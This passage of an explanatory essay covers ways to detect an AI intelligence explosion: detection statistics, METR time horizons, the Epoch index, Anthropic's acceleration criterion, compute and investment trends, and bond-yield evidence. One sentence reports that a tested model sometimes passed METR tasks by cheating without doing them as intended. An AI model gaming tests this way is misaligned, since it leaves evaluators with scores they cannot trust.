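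Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 12 more improvements, by the formula. At the model's starting pace of about 15 improvements of 1% each month, one false alarm per 100 improvements would mean nearly two a year, and people would soon stop listening. Limiting them to one per decade would require a γ of about 1,860 and, by the formula, a delay of 39 improvements, which would take between five and six weeks at the doubled rate.

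Stronger evidence from each observation shortens the detection delay more than tolerating more false alarms does. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, an ideal observer who could see whether each word or word fragment was part of a hallucination would gain about 4.6 units of evidence from each one. At one false alarm in 100, the minimum delay would be a single word or fragment. When improvements start arriving twice as fast, each one supplies only 0.193 units, because exponential waits vary so much that short ones are common even when the rate hasn't changed.

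In an intelligence explosion, the rate would rise a little with every improvement rather than suddenly double at the start. Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that keep growing, such as a new wave of infections in a pandemic. For such changes, the detection delay is roughly the number of observations needed for the accumulated evidence to reach log γ.

Li and colleagues list an unknown start among the problems they haven't solved, but this formula gives a rough estimate for their model. With 1% improvements and one false alarm per decade, the alarm would come after about 150 improvements, or 7.4 months after the acceleration began, compared with 130 improvements and 6.6 months for the observer who knew the start. With doublings and one false alarm per 100 doublings, it would again take about nine doublings. Not knowing when the acceleration began therefore delays the alarm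 only slightly, as long as the observer knows the normal rate and how fast it would rise.

Liang and colleagues also consider a change that fades. If the evidence per observation falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the change, the total evidence grows so slowly that even a good detector performs very badly. A burst of AI progress with r below 1 could look like this once its pace had nearly returned to normal. An observer who missed the burst while it was strong would learn little from later data on the pace, even though the software might already have improved a hundredfold.

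## What measurements of AI progress can show about acceleration

People outside AI companies can't count improvements as they arrive, so they look for acceleration in the test results of successive models. The two best-known measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both point to a speed-up in 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress has kept accelerating since then, because the answer depends heavily on the starting point and units of the comparison.

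### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

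METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and runs it around eight times on each one, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR also times skilled people on the tasks or, where it has no timings, estimates how long they would take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results. In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are

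p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b,

where p is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after the change. (For models from before 2023, METR kept the old estimates.)

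| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress appears to have sped up a lot in both columns. But in the last row, switching to the new tasks raised the growth rate from about 10-fold a year to 17-fold. The switch also made the trend since 2023 steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, by 57% and 35%, and raised the estimates for several newer models.

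Over shorter periods, the choice of tasks can even determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in February, August and November 2025. On the old tasks their horizons were 56, 138 and 289 minutes, so the doubling time fell from 126 days between the first two models to 102 between the last two. On the new tasks their horizons were 60, 214 and 320 minutes, so the doubling time rose from 89 days to 188. Neither pattern is strong evidence of a change in pace, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

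In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, so the correction had little effect on the long-run trend.

### Where the tests run out

The more serious problem is that METR has little data on long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It has very few tasks longer than 16 hours and considers horizons above that length unreliable.

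In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by passing tasks without doing them as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring of those runs and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. A measurement this uncertain can't show whether the doubling time had shortened in the previous six months.

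Epoch AI finds that tests of AI tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach full marks. On a test of 100 questions, going from 97 correct answers to 98 raises the odds of a right answer from about 32:1 to 49:1, which could reflect a large improvement or one lucky guess.

The tasks are also easier to score than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them "cleaner" than real, economically valuable labour, and notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A shorter doubling time on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress at research, where success is often harder to define.

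### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the break in 2024

Epoch tries to get around the ceilings by combining many tests into one index. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores under the equation

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Some models were scored on both an old test and a new one, and their scores make it possible to compare results across the two. The index can therefore keep rising after the old test stops being useful.

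On this index the best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, as Epoch AI reported. Epoch AI dated a similar break in METR's time horizons to October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%. (METR's own windows make the change look larger, but only because they compare recent years with a trend that goes back to 2019.)

Epoch AI's method assumes a single break, so it can make a gradual acceleration look sudden. Suppose a hypothetical index gains 6 points in its first year, then 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the following years. The annual gain rises steadily by 2 points each year. But an analyst who splits the series in the middle will find an average gain of 8 points a year before the break and 14 after it, which looks like a sudden 75% speed-up. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than its method allows.

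In a later analysis, Epoch AI therefore fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each one predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for the earlier period and one for the later period, rather than from a curve that keeps bending upwards.

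According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. The straight line is consistent with a new method raising the pace once, whereas a runaway feedback loop would keep raising it.

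Even when progress is steady, its measured pace depends on which model the comparison starts from. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models were 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024, 142.7 for o1 in December and 147.1 for o3 the following April. The pace is 17.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3, but 13.4 from o1 to o3. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini is five points wide, about a third of a year's progress, so differences of this size are mostly noise.

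The estimated pace before April 2024 may also be wrong, since Epoch warns that its values from before 2023 are very uncertain. If that pace was 10 points a year instead of 8, the speed-up was 50% rather than 90%.

### How the unit affects the shape of the curve

Walsh's warning about the choice of scale applies to measures of AI too. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess, where programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and each 400 points gained multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gained 100 points a year would improve its odds against a fixed opponent 1.8-fold each year and about 300-fold in ten years. The same progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds.

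The Epoch index is similar in that each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, e^a. Even a steady gain of 14 points a year therefore means that those odds grow exponentially.

Ord also shows that a change of scale can hide faster-than-exponential growth. In his A log A example, someone who plotted only the logarithm of A would see ordinary exponential growth. A true blow-up is harder to hide, because if a quantity rises without limit before some date, so does its logarithm.

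However, a measure can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. In METR's curve, h depends on the odds of success, which become infinite when a model never fails. Suppose b is 1 and a model fails on 4% of one-hour tasks, then on 3% a month later, then 2%, then 1%, and finally none. Its time horizon rises from 24 hours to about 32, 49 and 99 hours, and then becomes infinite. An analyst who saw only the horizons would find that the doubling time shrank every month and the horizon blew up in finite time, although the error rate fell by just one percentage point a month.

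Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the choice of measure. A system with an infinite METR horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's set, which cover a fairly narrow range of computer work, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A sharp upward bend in time horizons is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless other measures bend as well.

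No measure of general ability has natural units. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The essay also notes that tests and models influence each other. The speed-up in 2024 is more convincing because it appeared in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons, but the two are not fully independent checks.

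### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. A company that buys chips faster or hires more researchers will also speed up. Epoch notes that the 2024 break roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. People made those changes, which could explain the break even if AI did none of the research.

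Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safety measures the company will take as its models improve, includes a test for whether AI is accelerating AI progress. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a two-part test (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

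Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. A confidential version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

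In September, Anthropic again judged that it had not met the criterion. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published alongside Claude Opus 5.5 that month. By early November, Anthropic had written in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the criterion.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the earlier verdict. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

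### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

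The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is strong evidence of some acceleration, but it is unclear whether the ratio has reached 2, the figure in Anthropic's policy. If the interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is roughly 40%.

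That calculation also assumes METR chose the right comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

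The baseline may also be too low. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Anthropic's criterion is twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much, so using an unusually slow period as the baseline would make the threshold seem closer than it is.

A single large jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and one exceptional model adds 8 more. That year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual rate, even if progress then returns to 15 points a year. Mowshowitz grants that the public models could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

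The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Adding new internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. An outsider who waited for the public releases would have had weaker evidence and received it later.

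### How much of the speed-up is AI

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. A strict reader of the policy might want AI to supply the whole doubling, which at an 80% share would require total progress of 2.25 times the old rate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads the policy less strictly and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if the rule is as she describes it, requiring only that AI plausibly be the cause.

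Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

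In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In a METR trial described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers thought that early-2025 AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

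Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra divides progress into more computing power and better software. If each accounted for half of past progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, labour must become nine times as productive to triple the pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each step depends on a rough assumption, so the agreement with the staff's figure of 12 could easily be a coincidence.

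### Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He found that the results of OpenAI's models were flat on tasks taken from the company's real research. These are the tasks on which one would most expect improvement if AI were quickly becoming a better researcher. OpenAI, meanwhile, says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

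Naam's and METR's readings are compatible because they concern different companies and different quantities. Naam looked at what models can do on research tasks, while METR looked at how quickly a company whose staff use such models improves its next model. METR's interviewees said that progress at Anthropic came mainly from AI assistance, not from AI working alone. Models could save researchers a lot of time on coding and analysis without getting better at the hardest parts of a project.

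If Naam is right, though, the speed-up may not compound. Each further speed-up would require AI to take over more of the research, and flat results on research tasks would suggest that the gains from AI assistance will level off. Cotra takes the possibility of compounding seriously enough to warn that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but said that it was not confident in this and that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

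One doubling of the pace could be either a permanent step up or the start of a runaway loop. If Anthropic's rate doubled again while its computing power grew no faster than before, a one-time change of method would be a much less convincing explanation.

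## Compute, investment and market prices as leading indicators

Test scores can show an acceleration only after the better models exist. Companies order chips, build data centers and raise money well before that, so watching these inputs might give an earlier warning.

A good leading indicator changes before the outcome does, is linked to it by a known mechanism, and has rarely changed without the outcome following. Building permits meet all three criteria as an indicator of new houses, because builders need a permit before they start and use most of the permits they get. Nobody can check the third criterion for a singularity, because none has happened. The nearest substitute is to look at how similar surges in investment have ended.

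### Training compute, chips and power

The compute (total number of calculations) used to train the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training with more compute has consistently produced better models. However, training compute gives outsiders little early warning, because they can usually estimate it only after a model's release, when they can also test the model itself.

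Chip sales are visible sooner. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing at 2.5-fold a year while the largest training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, the share of the stock those runs need will double every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's share could therefore double about three times before reaching 100%.

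Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. If an intelligence explosion depends on reaching a certain level of compute, this slowdown could postpone it by a year or more.

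Data centre construction gives the longest warning. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough power for a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest one known to Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. An observer in late 2026 can use chip orders, building sites and applications for grid connections to make a reasonable estimate of how much computing power companies will have in 2028, but can't tell from these what the companies will use it for.

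### Capital spending and revenue

Capital spending is what a company pays for lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned about $640 billion, and all four have since raised their plans. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

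Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle and compare the total with the American economy. (The spending is worldwide, so the percentages are approximate.)

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of five firms, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

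None of the five companies had published a plan for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts and other commitments. For example, Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Some of them start as late as its 2031 financial year. Commitments like these are visible earlier than spending, though companies can renegotiate them.

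Capital spending does badly on the third test. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and the boom ended in a crash. Investors were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many lost their money because they built too much too early. A forecaster who uses AI spending to predict when powerful AI will arrive could also expect it too early.

The reason for a change in spending also matters. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity, which is not evidence that it was less confident in AI. A shortage of cash would be more serious. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.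 Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and capital spending. These companies now depend on savings, loans or new shareholders to keep building at this rate.

Revenue helps to show whether they can. Quarterly sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing division, grew 48% in a year to $33.2 billion, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Investors still worried about slower growth in the companies' older businesses, and Google's owner, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day.

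Revenue is a weaker sign of an intelligence explosion than spending, because customers pay for models that already exist. A company could also sell a lot of AI for customer service and office work without any of it improving AI research. Revenue growth is mainly useful for judging whether companies can afford the next round of chips.

### What firms must believe to spend this much

Investment partly reflects what investors expect, so one can try to infer their expectations from it. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to make the investment expected by 2027 just worthwhile. Depending on whether further jumps follow, AI would then add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

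This calculation usefully shows how much the companies are betting, but it assumes that they are investing sensibly. In 1999, the same calculation would have wrongly implied a prosperous future for telecommunications companies. Treating the spending as evidence also risks counting one opinion twice. If executives buy chips because they have read forecasts of rapid AI progress, and forecasters then predict earlier dates because executives are buying chips, nobody has learned anything new about AI. The spending is still some evidence, because more chips make faster progress possible, but it is not independent of the expectations that caused it.

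### How forecasters turned compute into dates

The best-known attempt to get a date from these inputs is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the industrial revolution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe her starting point as an estimate of how many calculations the human brain performs per second. The argument then runs as follows:

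1. Use the brain estimate to work out how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI system.
2. Project how much compute a dollar will buy in each future year.
3. Project how much a developer will be willing to spend on one training run.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, and find the year in which the product reaches the amount in step 1.

If the requirement is R, the largest run so far is C, and affordable compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

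ln(R/C) / ln g.

According to Epoch AI's current figures, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying them gives annual growth in training compute of g ≈ 5.2, close to the measured 5-fold. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list of findings, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If transformative AI needed 10³⁰, a number chosen purely for illustration, that would be 2,000 times as much, and reaching it would take 4.7 years at 5-fold annual growth. If spending stopped rising and only chips improved, it would take 19 years.

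The same arithmetic shows why dates from this method are so uncertain, since nobody knows R to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error in R moves the date by only 1.4 years while compute grows 5-fold a year, but by almost six years once spending levels off. Spending will have to level off at some point, because if the $740 billion of planned capital spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would match the whole output of the United States in three years. If the present boom doesn't reach the requirement fairly soon, the wait could therefore be very long.

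Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2030, a median of 2050 and a 20% chance that it would arrive after 2100. Two years later she moved the median to 2040.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model gave a median of 2043 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to perform all the cognitive tasks that people perform. He built it on a model of economic growth in which partly capable AI can already speed up the research and investment that lead to better AI. This is more realistic than extending fixed trends because the growth factor g depends on how good AI has become. But the model needs estimates of how strongly each part of this feedback loop affects the others, and these are as uncertain as the returns ratio r.

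Neither median date has arrived, so nobody can yet say which was better, but the inputs are easier to check. Training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this, since improvement of 1.49-fold a year compounds to about 11-fold over six years. Most of the growth came from larger budgets, which are harder to predict than chip prices because they depend on decisions by a few companies.

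### Progress that the inputs miss

Training compute can fall while models improve. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI had apparently found that it could get better results from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model. An observer who ranked the two models by training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

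Better methods of this kind raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Efficiency gains directly speed up progress. In the illustration above, if better algorithms halved the compute required every year, the wait would fall from 4.7 years to 3.3. But these gains give outsiders almost no warning, because a new algorithm needs no orders two years ahead and no grid connection, and researchers usually measure efficiency by comparing finished models.

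An intelligence explosion driven by software alone might therefore leave little trace in records of chip sales and construction. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, a company that ordered a gigawatt data centre on the day of full automation would still be waiting for it about 17 months later, when the ninth doubling ended. The clearest change might be in how a company divided its existing chips between customers and research, but companies rarely publish that split.

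The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is a mild example of a change that anyone watching only the growth of training compute would have missed.

Hardware data are much more useful for anticipating a slowdown, or for showing that a forecast requires more chips than anyone can build in time, than for showing that a feedback loop has begun.

### Why interest rates might rise before transformative AI

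Market prices combine the beliefs of many people who lose money if they are wrong, so they might reflect information that no single indicator contains. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. They start from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is here the real interest rate, not the returns ratio. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises or falls, and g is the expected growth rate.

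People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. With a time preference rate of 1% and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Actual rates were far below that. In the original online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues reported a 30-year US real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% the year before. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who bet on rising rates could make a lot of money. Rates were still lower than Silicon Valley's expectations implied in March 2026, when Halperin discussed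 the reasons in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that money will be worthless to them by the time a bond pays out, because they are either dead or unimaginably rich. The extra annual yield they need on a bond lasting T years is

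−ln(1 − p) / T.

| Probability that money becomes worthless | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not consider transformative AI almost certain within ten years, but they give little evidence of whether investors put the chance within thirty years at 2% or 10%. That difference would change yields by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and ageing populations and many other things move long-term rates by more than that.

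### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The most damaging objection is that the people who get rich from AI may not be the ones who buy safe bonds. Chow and colleagues expected this to matter little, since wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and 30% growth would have to benefit the whole economy. But in a later model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, people who own shares in AI gain most of the new wealth, while workers who fear for their wages keep saving and accept very low interest in return for safety.

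Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite. In its model, people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives get control of more AI labour, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand. Investors will then hold bonds only if bonds return as much as they could gain from this competition, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. The two models differ in what people expect to do with their savings, and no historical case shows which is closer to the truth.

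Fear of a bad outcome can also hold interest rates down even when expected growth is high, because people save more when the future is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter calculate long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the rate by five percentage points.

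Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the further complication that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it includes new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy twenty extra years of healthy life in 2050 has a good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

Share prices are also an ambiguous indicator, because the prospect of a singularity could raise or lower them overall. Chow and colleagues point out that fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a growing fear of extinction would lower share prices.

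### Bond yields around model releases

One can check how interest rates move when news about AI arrives, instead of looking at their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this with US government bonds. The first version covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

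On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began up to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite, a rise in yields, if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the result. They measured the change in yields around 30 random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. After they corrected for having tested many kinds of bond, a result as extreme as the real one came up about 4% of the time when they counted 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% when they counted 30. A second method, which shifts the whole series of yields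 in time, gave 8% and 15%. This is moderate evidence that the releases mattered, and it is weaker when more days are counted.

The result is clearer when the releases are separated by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.04 for the longer one, but showed no clear change around the other 13. Dropping any single release date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

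If investors respond to news about AI timelines, yields should rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI would exist by 2040 rose slightly on average even around those 13 releases.

The falling yields are harder to interpret. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start, in late 2022, with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, which compounds to 59% over thirty years. That is very hard to believe, because Chow and colleagues concluded from low interest rates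 that the same investors expected no such outcome.

Andrews and Farboodi accept that the model's assumptions are implausible and consider alternatives. AI gains might go to rich households that save most of their income and want safe assets, or to shareholders while the buyers of bonds become poorer, as in Maresca's later model. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

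The finding also depends on which releases are included. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only closed models, which people can use but not download. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the economist Daniel Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download along with their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. He found that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median open release. With both kinds included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

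Anyone using bond yields as an alarm would have to decide in advance whether a rise or a fall counts as a warning. Chow and colleagues' argument implies a rise, while Maresca's later model and the closed releases both point to a fall. A movement of several percentage points in either direction would still be worth investigating if it had no other obvious cause.

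## How precursor-based forecasting has worked in other fields

Small earthquakes have become more frequent before many volcanic eruptions, so volcanologists know in advance to treat an increase as a warning sign. They can also check each warning against whether the volcano then erupted. Seismologists, ecologists and climate scientists have looked for precursors in their own fields, with mixed results.

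### Dating an eruption from small earthquakes

Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, proposed a way to turn the increase into a date. Volcanologists call it the failure forecast method, because it treats an eruption as the moment when strained rock breaks. If R is the number of earthquakes per day, Voight's equation is

dR/dt = K R^α,

where K and α are constants and α is usually between 1 and 2. This is Sandberg's blow-up equation again, so R becomes infinite at a finite date whenever α is above 1. No volcano produces infinitely many earthquakes a day, but volcanologists take the date as the likely time of the eruption.

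The calculation is simplest when α is 2, because 1/R then falls in a straight line, as 1/N did for world population. Suppose the number of earthquakes per day rises from 10 to 20 over ten days. 1/R then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and if it keeps falling at that pace, it will reach zero ten days later.

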